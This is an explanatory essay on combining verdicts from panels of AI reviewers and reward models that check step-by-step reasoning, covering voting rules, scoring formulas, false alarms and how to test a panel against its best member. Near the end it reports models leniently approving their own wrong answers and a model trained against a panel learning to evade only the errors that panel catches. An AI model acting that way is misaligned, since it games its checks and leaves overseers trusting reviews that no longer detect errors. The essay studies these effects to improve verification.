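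An organiser who wants reviewers to admit uncertainty should report undecided steps under their own label, separately from errors, and record what evidence would settle them. If abstentions count as wrong answers, a panel can't lower its score by guessing. Ji's scoring counted them this way, and the best rewritten prompt raised accuracy on 120 claims from 53.3% to 59.2% only by turning seven abstentions into correct verdicts. *VeriHarness* marks open claims in its record and, where the format allows, presents both readings to the user.

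### Settling one disputed step

Suppose a proof about whole numbers contains the step "*n*² is divisible by 12, so *n* is divisible by 12." Two critics pass it, but a third flags it because "the rule works for prime numbers, but 12 is not prime". A majority vote would accept the step, but the organiser investigates.

First, another reviewer receives the step and the objection, without the vote count. It agrees that 12 isn't prime but says this doesn't prove the step wrong, because the rule also works for 6, which isn't prime either. The organiser therefore neither rejects the step nor dismisses the objection.

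The next step is a test on which the two sides must disagree. If the step is right, every whole number whose square is divisible by 12 is itself divisible by 12. A program tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at 6, because 36 is divisible by 12 but 6 is not. The organiser rejects the step, even though two of the three critics passed it, and stores the counterexample with the verdict. No discussion or adjudicator is needed. The author can replace the claim with "*n* is divisible by 6", which is true, and the reviewers then recheck any later step that used the original claim.

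If the program had found no counterexample among the first million numbers, the question would still be open, because a claim about all whole numbers needs a proof. The organiser would send the objection and the test result to all three critics and ask each for a proof or a counterexample. If they still disagreed, an adjudicator from another model family would check any proof they offered line by line, and could answer "undecided". The organiser would then weigh the cost of a mathematician's time against the harm a mistake could do, and either consult a mathematician or mark the step as unsupported and ask its author for a proof.

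## From verdicts on steps to a verdict on the whole argument

After the panel has judged every step, the organiser must then decide whether to accept the whole argument. A high share of correct steps is weak grounds for accepting it. Pandit and colleagues found that more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps in Hard2Verify were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. They marked steps wrong if they relied on earlier errors. Marking those steps more leniently would raise the share of correct steps, but the number of fully correct solutions would still be 4.

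A decision on the whole argument requires two aggregations, one across reviewers and one across steps. The organiser can combine the reviewers' verdicts on each step and then combine the results across steps. Or each reviewer can reach a verdict on the whole argument, and the organiser can then count those verdicts. The two orders can give opposite results.

### Three objections to three different steps

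Suppose a proof has three steps, all of them necessary, and each of three reviewers flags a different one.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Flag | Pass | Pass | Reject |
| Reviewer B | Pass | Flag | Pass | Reject |
| Reviewer C | Pass | Pass | Flag | Reject |
| Majority | Pass, 2–1 | Pass, 2–1 | Pass, 2–1 | Reject, 3–0 |

If the panel votes on each step, the proof passes. If it votes on the whole proof, all three reviewers reject it.

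Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with the same pattern of votes. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so every premise has a majority but nobody supports giving up the pay rise. Legal scholars had already found the problem in courts, where one majority of judges may find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant's conduct would breach it, but no majority finds the defendant liable.

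Changing the voting rule can't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A panel that votes on steps gives up equal treatment of propositions, because it derives the verdict on the whole proof from those votes instead of voting on it. A panel can instead require a very large majority for every judgement and leave the rest undecided. For three steps and a conclusion, the majority must exceed three-quarters, so a panel of three must be unanimous.

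The any-flag rule avoids the conflict because one flag on any step rejects the proof, whether reviewers' votes are combined on each step or on the whole proof. With higher thresholds, the two methods can give different verdicts, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) defines this problem for voting thresholds in general. Under majority voting, a vote on the whole proof is always at least as strict as votes on each step. If a majority flags the same step, that majority also rejects the proof, but a majority can reject the proof when its members flag different steps.

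Neither majority reflects the evidence well here. If 10% of steps are wrong and each reviewer, as in the earlier example, detects 60% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones, a step with one flag and two passes has a 19% chance of being wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.81³, or 53%. Because this is close to even, the organiser should investigate the three objections before accepting or rejecting the proof.

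### How false alarms build up

A long argument gives reviewers many chances to object to something correct. If a panel rejects a correct step with probability *f*, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, it rejects a correct argument of *s* steps with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ

With three independent reviewers who each flag 5% of correct steps, *f* is 14.3% under the any-flag rule and 0.7% under a majority vote. A correct ten-step argument therefore fails 78.5% of the time under the any-flag rule and 7.0% of the time under a majority vote on each step.

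| Length of correct argument | Any flag | Majority on each step | Majority on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 53.7% | 3.6% | 13.0% |
| 10 steps | 78.5% | 7.0% | 35.4% |
| 30 steps | 99.0% | 19.6% | 88.2% |

To keep false rejections of ten-step arguments below 5%, each reviewer's false-alarm rate would have to be under 0.2% with the any-flag rule. A majority vote on each step would allow a rate of up to about 4.2%.

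The columns differ less when reviewers make the same mistakes. If the three reviewers always gave the same verdicts, every rule would reject 40.1% of correct ten-step arguments, the same as a single reviewer.

Adding reviewers can make a vote on the whole argument less accurate. A reviewer who flags 10% of correct steps will reject a correct ten-step proof 65% of the time. Since that is more than half, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and a larger panel is more likely to reject the proof. A majority vote on each step becomes more accurate as the panel grows, because each reviewer accepts 90% of correct steps.

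### Which order suits a proof

*Democracy and Argument*, a short version of Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), compares the accuracy of the two orders. In its example, a university department decides whether a candidate deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. Bovens and Rabinowicz call a vote on each requirement "premise-based" and a vote on tenure itself "conclusion-based".

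If the aim is to be right for the right reasons, premise-based voting is better. Whenever a majority judges both requirements correctly, a majority also judges each one correctly, but the reverse isn't true. If any correct decision will do, premise-based voting is still usually better. Conclusion-based voting can do better when the panel is small, its members are not very competent and few candidates deserve tenure, because some voters then reach the correct decision by mistake. For example, a voter might overlook poor research but wrongly object to good teaching.

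The same thing happens with reasoning steps. Suppose a ten-step proof has one wrong step. The three reviewers above would reject it 67.0% of the time by voting on each step and 84.1% of the time by voting on the whole proof. Under either method, a majority flags the wrong step only 64.8% of the time. The remaining rejections depend on false alarms elsewhere in the proof. If a missed error and a false rejection are equally harmful, voting on the whole proof is better only when more than about 62% of proofs are flawed.

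Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, work out how unequal harms affect the choice between premise-based and conclusion-based voting. In their model, every voter is equally accurate on true and false premises, and a bad case has one false premise out of two. With three voters, premise-based voting is better unless the share of the total weight placed on false acceptances exceeds the voters' accuracy. If the voters are right 80% of the time, conclusion-based voting is better only when a false acceptance is more than four times as harmful as a false rejection. This threshold is higher for larger panels.

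On real solutions, lucky mistakes can also raise a reviewer's score, and accumulated false alarms can lower it. Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as rejected if a reviewer flagged any of its steps. gpt-oss-20B had a balanced F1 of 70.9 on steps but 83.3 on whole solutions, where it could get credit for rejecting a flawed solution over the wrong step. UniversalPRM-7B's score fell from 60.3 on steps to 41.5 on whole solutions. Its published averages on whole solutions correspond to rates of about 82% and 28%, which are probably the shares of flawed solutions it rejected and sound ones it passed.

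The reasons for a rejection matter when someone has to act on it. *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2012) gives the example of a job applicant rejected on false grounds, who can contest the decision even if it was right. Similarly, a proof's author who receives a mistaken objection will look for the error in the wrong step.

For a proof in which every step is necessary, the panel should therefore vote on the steps first and reject the proof if any step fails. This order also suits panels that include specialists, because a calculator, for example, can't give a verdict on a whole proof. The studies above don't cover such panels. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* notes that earlier comparisons assumed that every member judged every proposition.

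### Arguments with redundant support

Many arguments contain unnecessary steps. Some are irrelevant to the answer, and Jacovi and colleagues don't let those invalidate a chain of reasoning. Others belong to one of several lines of support, any of which would be enough on its own.

Suppose a conclusion follows from either of two separate five-step lines of reasoning. If one line has a wrong step, the conclusion still has good support from the other. With the same three reviewers and a majority vote on each step, a rule that rejects the argument whenever any step fails would wrongly reject it 67.0% of the time. The panel should instead accept the argument if every step in at least one line passes.

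With that rule, the order of voting matters much less. Voting on each step rejects 0.1% of fully correct arguments, and voting on the whole argument rejects 0.8%. If each line contains one wrong step, either order rejects the argument about 43% of the time.

The vote on steps keeps a small advantage, but it works only if someone has recorded which steps can replace which, and often nobody can. For example, a diagnosis may rest on five clues, with no rule for how many must hold. A vote on the whole argument suits such cases better, because each reviewer can weigh the support that remains after setting aside the clues they reject. The organiser should still collect flags on individual clues so that the author knows what to correct.

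When an argument has redundant lines of reasoning, the organiser must also decide whether the panel votes on each line or on whether at least one line works. Suppose one reviewer accepts only the first line, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. Each line fails by two votes to one, but the claim that at least one line works passes by two votes to one. Bovens and Rabinowicz call premise-based voting "unstable" for this reason. The organiser should choose what the panel votes on before seeing any verdicts, to avoid picking the option that gives a preferred result.

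### Minimum, product and mean

With process reward models, the organiser needs a formula to combine the step scores. The table compares four formulas on invented proofs. The geometric mean of *s* scores is their product raised to the power 1/*s*.

| Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Ten at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
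| Five at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twenty at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The **minimum** gives an argument the score of its worst step. It catches the probable error in the first row, but it doesn't reflect how many other steps are doubtful. One mistaken low score can also cause a long argument to be rejected.

The **product** has the clearest meaning. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that every step is correct. The steps needn't be independent, because each score is conditional on the earlier steps. Longer arguments get lower products, which is reasonable if each step adds a risk of error. But if a model gives 0.95 to obvious restatements, an author can lower the product just by explaining more.

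Leaving out a necessary step can also raise the product. For example, deleting a step that scored 0.80 raises a product of 0.40 to 0.50, unless the scores of other steps fall. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested the effect of deletions by removing a step from one of 32 solutions to a problem and having a process reward model score that solution again. The deletion changed which solution came first more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all 14 combinations of model and problem set, with an average difference of 9.6 percentage points. The difference was much smaller for some models, and a change in the top solution isn't always harmful.

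The **mean** lets good steps compensate for a fatal one. In the table, it ranks the proof with a probable error above the proof with ten fairly good steps. The geometric mean ranks them correctly but still gives the flawed proof 0.73, and adding more good steps would raise that score. Either mean may be useful for judging a solution's general quality, but neither is safe for deciding whether a proof is valid.

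The right formula also depends on how the developers trained the model. If they trained it to predict eventual success, each step's score already includes the risk of failure at later steps, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk several times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the score of the last step worked better than the product or minimum for these models. The product and minimum worked better for models trained on human labels or on the verdicts of a language model.

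### Why choosing an answer is a different test

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the three basic formulas in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. In their method, a process reward model guides a small language model as it writes each step, and the final answer is the most common one among several solutions. They also tested a simpler method that takes 25 finished solutions and weights each one's vote by its score. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics, science, common-sense and logic questions.

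| Method | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided writing | 63.1% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| Weighted vote on finished solutions | 59.4% | 61.1% | 56.9% |

Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that the formula has only a small effect. That fits the first row better than the second, where the range is 4.2 points. The minimum's lead in the second row comes entirely from a set of 100 logic puzzles. On the other four sets, the minimum and product are almost equal, and the mean is about 3 points lower.

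The formula may still matter for checking proofs, despite these results. The test counted only final answers, so a solution with a serious error still counted as correct if its answer was right. The test also compared solutions to the same question. If those have similar lengths, the product lowers all their scores by similar amounts and hardly changes their ranking. But a reviewer of a single proof has to compare its score with a fixed threshold, so the penalty for length can decide the verdict.

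In Zheng's tests with one Qwen process reward model, the product and the geometric mean of the step scores each chose a correct answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems, but they chose different solutions on 121 of those problems. On 500 harder problems, the product was right on 372 and the geometric mean on 369, and they chose different solutions on 216. Because the tests checked only answers, they can't show whether one formula chose solutions with better reasoning.

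*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean of the step scores slightly better for choosing answers but adopted the minimum, because a single error invalidates a proof. The minimum is the better choice for proof checking. An organiser with well-calibrated scores can also use the product to find arguments with many slightly doubtful steps.

### Reducing false rejections

Asking for better evidence may reduce false alarms while missing fewer errors than a higher threshold on each step would. The system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* marks a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific fault:

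- a false statement;
- an inference that doesn't follow from the written premises;
- a contradiction with something already verified;
- a misused theorem.

Failing to fill in a difficult argument doesn't count as finding a flaw, so the step stays open. The system then re-examines each reported flaw and reopens the step if the objection is only a quibble about wording or convention.

If a second pass confirms 90% of real flaws and 20% of imaginary ones, as in the earlier example, the panel would reject 25.1% of correct ten-step proofs under the any-flag rule, instead of 78.5%. It would still reject 87.9% of proofs with one wrong step, compared with 67.0% for a majority vote on each step. If the demand for evidence also cut each reviewer's false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% without reducing detection, the panel would reject only 11.2% of correct proofs. The real gain may be smaller, because the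 remaining false alarms could be more convincing.

An open step can still keep the system from accepting a sound proof, because the system must verify every step and gives up after five attempts in a row without progress. In one of the three valid proofs that it failed to verify, specialists would have taken a property of a mathematical group for granted, but the model lacked knowledge of this convention. An organiser should report such a proof as "not verified" and ask an expert about the open step, instead of telling the author that the proof is wrong.

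### Checking how the steps fit together

An argument can fail even though all its steps are correct. For example, a proof that *x*³ = 8 has exactly one real solution is incomplete if it shows only that 2 is a solution.

Incomplete proofs with no wrong steps are common enough that completeness needs its own check. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses the proof checker Lean to help people write proofs in ordinary language. Experts examined 137 proofs from its user studies and found a wrong step in 57. Another 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete, so a panel that judged every step perfectly would have accepted them all.

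*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, adds a final review in which several reviewers separately read the original problem and the complete proof. They look for missing cases, definitions that change between sections, results used under the wrong assumptions, and a conclusion that differs from the original claim. They also check whether the proof relies on a result that an earlier reviewer accepted only conditionally. The system merges duplicate objections but keeps distinct ones. It rejects the proof if there is even one concrete fatal defect, however many reviewers approve it.

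That rule makes sense because perhaps only one reviewer will notice a missing case. But it is another use of the any-flag rule, so these objections need the same evidence and second pass as flags on steps. Of the 56 fully correct proofs in the *LeanSide* study, the system marked 4 as incomplete and 11 as containing an error.

An organiser can make the final review more specific by having the reviewer list everything the problem requires before reading the proof. For the equation above, the list would say that a solution exists and that there is no other. The reviewer then matches each item to the steps that establish it, and any item with no matching step is a gap in the proof.

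## Comparing a panel with its best single reviewer

A panel costs more to run than one reviewer, so it should do better than its best member alone, which is a much harder test than beating its average member. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, analysed the verdicts of 13 chiropractors and radiologists on 300 X-rays of the lower back. They scored each person by detection rate minus false-alarm rate, then compared majority votes in random groups of three to nine people with each group's average member. The majority vote did better in every group.

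They then compared the majority vote of groups of three with the judgement of each group's best member. They used 70% of the images to identify the best member and the other 30% to compare that person with the majority, and repeated this with 500 random splits. The majority tended to win when the average gap between two members' scores was below about 17 points, and the best member tended to win above that. By this rule, a group whose members score 70, 60 and 50 should vote because the average gap is about 13 points, while a group with scores of 80, 60 and 40 should rely on its best member because the gap is about 27.

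Choosing the best reviewer on separate data matters because a top score is partly luck. If nine reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the highest score on 100 steps will be about 86%. Comparing a panel with that score makes the panel look worse than it is. Trying many panels and reporting only the best creates the opposite bias. *SLMJury* tested all ten possible three-member panels of its top five judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, but the weakest panel scored 88.82%, so picking a panel in advance would probably have gained nothing over the best judge.

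### One strong reviewer and two weaker ones

A panel can be less accurate than its best member, as in the earlier example of one voter who is right 90% of the time and two who are each right 60% of the time. If the three err independently, the two weaker voters correct the strong one in 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of cases and overrule a right decision in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4%. The majority is therefore right 90 + 3.6 − 14.4 = 79.2% of the time.

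Log-odds weighting avoids the loss by giving the strong voter enough weight to decide every case. This brings accuracy back to 90%, but the other two votes never change the result. With three independent voters, the best rule is always either a plain majority or the strongest voter alone. For the majority to beat a 90% voter, two equally good partners must each be right more than 75% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time, the majority reaches 92.8%. The 75% threshold would be higher if the two partners shared mistakes.

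### Early panels of language models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a Panel of LLM Evaluators with three small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The models judged whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table shows agreement with human judgements, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
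|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.873 (Haiku) |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

In the paper, the panel's kappa was higher than its best member's by 0.014 and 0.004 on two datasets and lower by 0.006 on the third. The paper's headline result is that the panel beat GPT-4, which was not a member, at less than a seventh of the price. GPT-4 was a weak judge for this task, and adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

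These results therefore don't contradict later work such as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where the best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. A panel can beat an outside judge and still do almost no better than its best member. The 2024 panel did have one practical advantage, since nobody had to know in advance whether Haiku or Command R would be better on a given set.

Multi-Agent Verification, the system of "aspect verifiers" from Lifshitz and colleagues, was tested on a larger scale in 2025. Eight models each wrote 16 candidate solutions to problems in competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge, programming and graduate-level science. Verifiers built on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini approved or rejected each candidate, and the system returned the one with the most approvals. The test compared the system with a trained reward model that scored the same candidates.

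The panel won 21 of the 32 comparisons, tied five and lost six. On MATH, it chose a correct solution by Gemini 1.5 Flash 66.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the reward model. With GPT-4o's solutions, the panel scored 76.3% and the reward model 80.7%. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer, without a verifier, also beat the panel, at 77.3%.

The reward model wasn't a panel member either, but a smaller experiment came closer to the right comparison. Lifshitz and colleagues replaced the panel with its best verifier, asked as many times as the panel had members. The varied panel won seven of eight comparisons, but its average lead was only 1.2 points on general knowledge and 1.5 points on science, or 1.5 questions out of 100. For one model, the single verifier did six points better on science.

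Newer models have long since replaced all of these. In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026), the open model Gemma 4 31B solved 98.6% of a standard set of 500 MATH problems with its first answer. Choosing among three of its answers gave 98.4%, so a verifier could add almost nothing. Multi-Agent Verification also selected whole answers, which is easier than judging single steps.

### Panels on reasoning steps

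The best evidence on verifying individual steps comes from *Reasoning Jury*, in which Wang and colleagues ran several panels on Hard2Verify in 2026. Panel members first listed faulty steps separately, then discussed them under a moderator, which wrote the final list. The table gives balanced F1 scores.

| Panel | Best member alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Five strong models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
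| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |

Adding the other four reviewers to GPT-5.4 improved the score by only half a point, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. Without GPT-5.4, those four together scored eight points higher than the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, but still lower than GPT-5.4 alone.

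The last row suggests that much of the gain comes from reading a solution several times. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher than a panel of five different models that included it. Comparing a panel with one reading by its best member therefore unfairly favours the panel, since the best member might also improve with more readings. The most useful comparison would have been with repeated readings by GPT-5.4, which Wang and colleagues didn't report.

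Whether a panel beats its best reviewer can also depend on the voting rule. Members often missed errors or attached an objection to a different step, so a majority vote on each step detected only 38% to 63% of the errors. Majority voting scored roughly 9 to 26 points below discussion, depending on the panel. The panel with GPT-5.4 would therefore have scored about 75 at most under majority voting, well below GPT-5.4 alone. Accepting every member's objections gave most of the benefit of discussion and beat discussion for two of six panels.

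The three copies of gpt-oss-120b cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions, while a single reading by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7. But cheap reviewers may not need a panel to compete with expensive ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference proof and a marking scheme. Two of three cheap models were statistically no worse than leading models at matching human decisions, and so was the panel of all three. Using just one of those two models could have saved most of the money.

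### "Verification Beats Voting"

One call to a stronger reviewer can help more than several votes. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers differed, a checker saw one solution for each different answer, without the vote counts, and could overturn the majority. The checker was either the larger model gpt-oss-120b or the small model that had written the solutions.

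In the main method, the checker had to quote each fact a solution used, say whether the solution used it correctly, and test every condition the approach required. A fixed rule then accepted only solutions without a fault and kept the majority answer if none passed. In a simpler version, gpt-oss-120b reasoned freely and named the best solution. The table gives the share of problems with a correct final answer. MATH-500 is a sample of MATH, and JEEBench comes from Indian engineering entrance exams.

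| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four answers | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model checks itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured check | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free reasoning | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Correct answer among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The structured check by gpt-oss-120b corrected 148 wrong majority answers and spoiled only four right ones. With the same prompt and rule, the small models corrected 79 and spoiled 157. Their approval rates explain the difference:

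| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions that the small model approves | 36.5% | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| Wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b approves | 1.8% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Correct solutions that the small model approves | 57.0% | 56.3% | 44.6% |
| Correct solutions that gpt-oss-120b approves | 86.7% | 60.8% | 25.0% |

The small models approved their own wrong solutions 8 to 85 times as often as gpt-oss-120b approved them. On JEEBench, they approved correct and wrong solutions at almost the same rate, so their approval was little evidence that a solution was correct.

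The odds rule from earlier sections shows how strong a check must be to overturn a vote. In a development sample from GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. Approval by the small model multiplies the odds of being right by 57.0 / 36.5, or 1.6, which raises 9.7% to about 15%. Approval by gpt-oss-120b multiplies them by 47.5, which raises 9.7% to about 84%, enough to overturn the majority. Agrawal and colleagues calculated the required multipliers before measuring either checker, and the calculation correctly predicted which one would help. Most of the answers that gpt-oss-120b overturned had less support than three of the four votes, so overturning them took less evidence.

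The self-checks failed even when the model identified the relevant condition. In one altered problem, a girl earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. The small model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted every mowing as paid.

Free reasoning by the same checker was more accurate than the structured form on all three sets and used fewer tokens. On JEEBench, the structured check abstained on 109 of the 138 problems where the majority was wrong and another candidate was right. In total, the structured check changed four right answers to wrong ones, compared with six for free reasoning, and corrected 148 wrong answers, compared with 264.

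The title is broader than the experiment, because the votes came from one weak model answering the same question repeatedly, not from a panel of reviewers. The checker also differed from the small models in size, family and training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of strength from that of independence. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have gpt-oss-120b solve the original problems. If it solved more of them than it could rescue by checking, it would make sense to use its answers and drop the small models.

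Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to validate, which could have favoured it. On the original problems alone, the structured check still beat the majority by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

### Reviewers that check their own work

Other studies confirm that models are too lenient with their own mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured a reviewer's gain as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that pass review are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a reviewer in the same family, and most from one in another family.

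Models that solved more problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve those from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain less from a separate self-check because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

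A lenient reviewer would approve many wrong answers whoever wrote them, so approving its own doesn't prove that it favours them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separated leniency from this bias using questions about medical images. Six models each judged every wrong answer any of them had given. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the others', even after adjustment for each reviewer's leniency and for how hard each model's answers were to judge.

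Multi-Agent Verification seems to be an exception, because verifiers built on GPT-4o mini raised that model's score on MATH from 69.0% to 76.0%, though voting among the model's 16 answers scored 74.7%. When Gemini 1.5 Flash checked its own answers, it scored 59.0%, the same as voting.

The best single reviewer may therefore change with the model that wrote the reasoning. An organiser who tests reviewers on solutions by many models should calculate each reviewer's rates separately for each of those models, because the reviewer with the best average may be a poor choice for checking work by models from its own family.

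### When a panel is worth its cost

Panels do best when their members catch different errors. A calculator and a source checker clearly fit this description, but two reviewers with different designs may still catch mostly the same errors. *Theoria* (2026) rewrites a solution as a chain of small, justified changes and checks each one. On 95 proofs with a planted error, it caught 90, while the same model reading whole proofs caught 79. Theoria missed only one of those 79, so a panel of the two would have caught 91.

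A panel also compares better with its best member when all the members are similarly skilled, as the X-ray readers and the models without GPT-5.4 showed. If one member is much better than the rest, the others mostly make the panel's judgements worse than that member's own. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a learned combination of nine verifiers scored 52.3%, compared with 59.3% for the best one. Weighting the members can help an uneven panel, as it did in Weaver, but this study had too few training examples to learn good weights.

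When nobody knows which reviewer is best, picking one is effectively picking at random, and a panel's vote usually beats a randomly chosen member. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that pooled diagnoses from doctors outperformed those of individual doctors, even with groups of two. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. A hospital with no record of its doctors' accuracy would benefit from pooling, but the study doesn't show that a group beats its best doctor.

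Panels may also suit graded marks better than verdicts of right or wrong, because averaging or taking the median reduces the effect of one unusually strict or lenient marker. *GradeLegal* (2026) found that panels beat their best member at marking German exams in both criminal and public law. *GPBam* (2026), a later test on public law, cites a gain of up to 0.15 in weighted kappa over the best member for this kind of marking.

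Adding even a weaker reviewer can be worthwhile when a missed error does enough harm. Suppose a strong reviewer detects 80% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones, and a weaker one detects 60% and flags 10%. If their errors are independent and either flag rejects a step, the pair detects 92% and flags 14.5%. In 1,000 steps with 100 errors, the second reviewer adds 12 caught errors and about 86 false alarms. If a miss loses 100 minutes and a false alarm loses 10, as before, the second reviewer saves 1,200 minutes and wastes about 860. If the second reviewer mostly caught the same errors as the first and added only four, it would save 400 minutes and still waste about 860.

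Shared errors are a good reason to use one reviewer instead of a panel. The case against a panel is even stronger when a reliable test is available. Quick program tests, for example, beat a panel of seven models. Reviewers can still check what the test doesn't cover, such as whether a formally correct proof addresses the original question.

### A protocol for the comparison

An organiser can compare a panel with its best member in four stages:

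1. Collect solutions from the model whose work the panel will review. Have experts label every step without seeing the reviewers' verdicts.
2. Split the problems into two sets, keeping all solutions to the same problem together.
3. Use the first set to choose the best single reviewer, the panel's members, the voting rule and all thresholds. Then fix these choices.
4. On the second set, run the panel, one reading by the best reviewer, and as many readings by that reviewer as the panel's budget would buy.

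The errors should be ones the model made naturally, because planted errors can give a misleading ranking. *Theoria* clearly beat whole-proof reading on planted errors. On real answers to very hard questions, however, 91.4% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 92.4% and 93.3% for two models that judged whole answers and accepted the same number of them.

A panel and its best single reviewer judge the same steps, so McNemar's test compares them on the steps where only one of them is right. If they were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right. For example, free reasoning beat the structured check on seven GSM8K cases and lost on none. If those two methods were equally good, a result this one-sided, in either direction, would happen by chance once in 64 times. The organiser should apply the test separately to wrong steps and correct steps, since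 a panel may catch more errors only by raising more false alarms.

Steps from the same problem aren't independent, however. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, each original problem had two versions and up to three models answered each version, so one problem could supply six related cases. To account for this, they also ran a bootstrap that resampled whole problems. On GSM8K, the 95% interval for the structured check's five-point gain was 3.6 to 6.7 points. If the interval for a panel's gain includes zero, the single reviewer is the better default because it needs fewer reviews.

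The organiser should also divide the panel's extra cost by the number of extra errors it catches. The cost should include the value of the time people spend on extra false alarms, which may exceed the price of running the models. In the example of the weaker second reviewer, people wasted about 71 minutes for each extra error caught. Agrawal and colleagues similarly calculated that each net correction on JEEBench took 40,700 extra tokens with free reasoning and 216,000 with the structured check.

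Removing one reviewer at a time shows which ones contribute. Wang and colleagues repeatedly dropped the member that had found the fewest errors missed by all the others. The panel with GPT-5.4 scored 84.4 with five members and 84.7 with two, so three of them were unnecessary. The panel of smaller open models fell from 80.8 with five members to 79.7 with four, 76.8 with three and 73.5 with two. The organiser should put each reviewer back before testing the next, and reset the threshold each time, since two flags out of five is a different rule from two out of four. Two near-copies will each look useless in this test because the other still finds the same errors, so the organiser should remove only one of them before repeating the test.

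The result is no longer reliable when a different model writes the reasoning. *OPV* (2025) found that most reasoning models could tell whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error, with F1 scores above 90%. Those solutions came from older models that don't reason at length, and newer models make subtler mistakes. A panel might be useful for catching these even if it was unnecessary before, or a different reviewer might now be the best.

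The panel also needs retesting after a model is trained against it, even if the reviewers stay the same. Wang and colleagues suggest using a panel's verdicts as a training signal, which would reward a model for avoiding errors that the panel catches but not those it misses. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 steps and the panel catches 80. After training, the model makes 30 errors in the same number of steps and the panel catches 12. Correct flags have fallen by 85%, which looks like great progress, but missed errors have fallen only from 20 to 18. The panel's detection rate has dropped from 80% to 40%, and the organiser can discover this only by having experts label new steps. Keeping one good reviewer out of the training also helps, because the model can't adapt to it.
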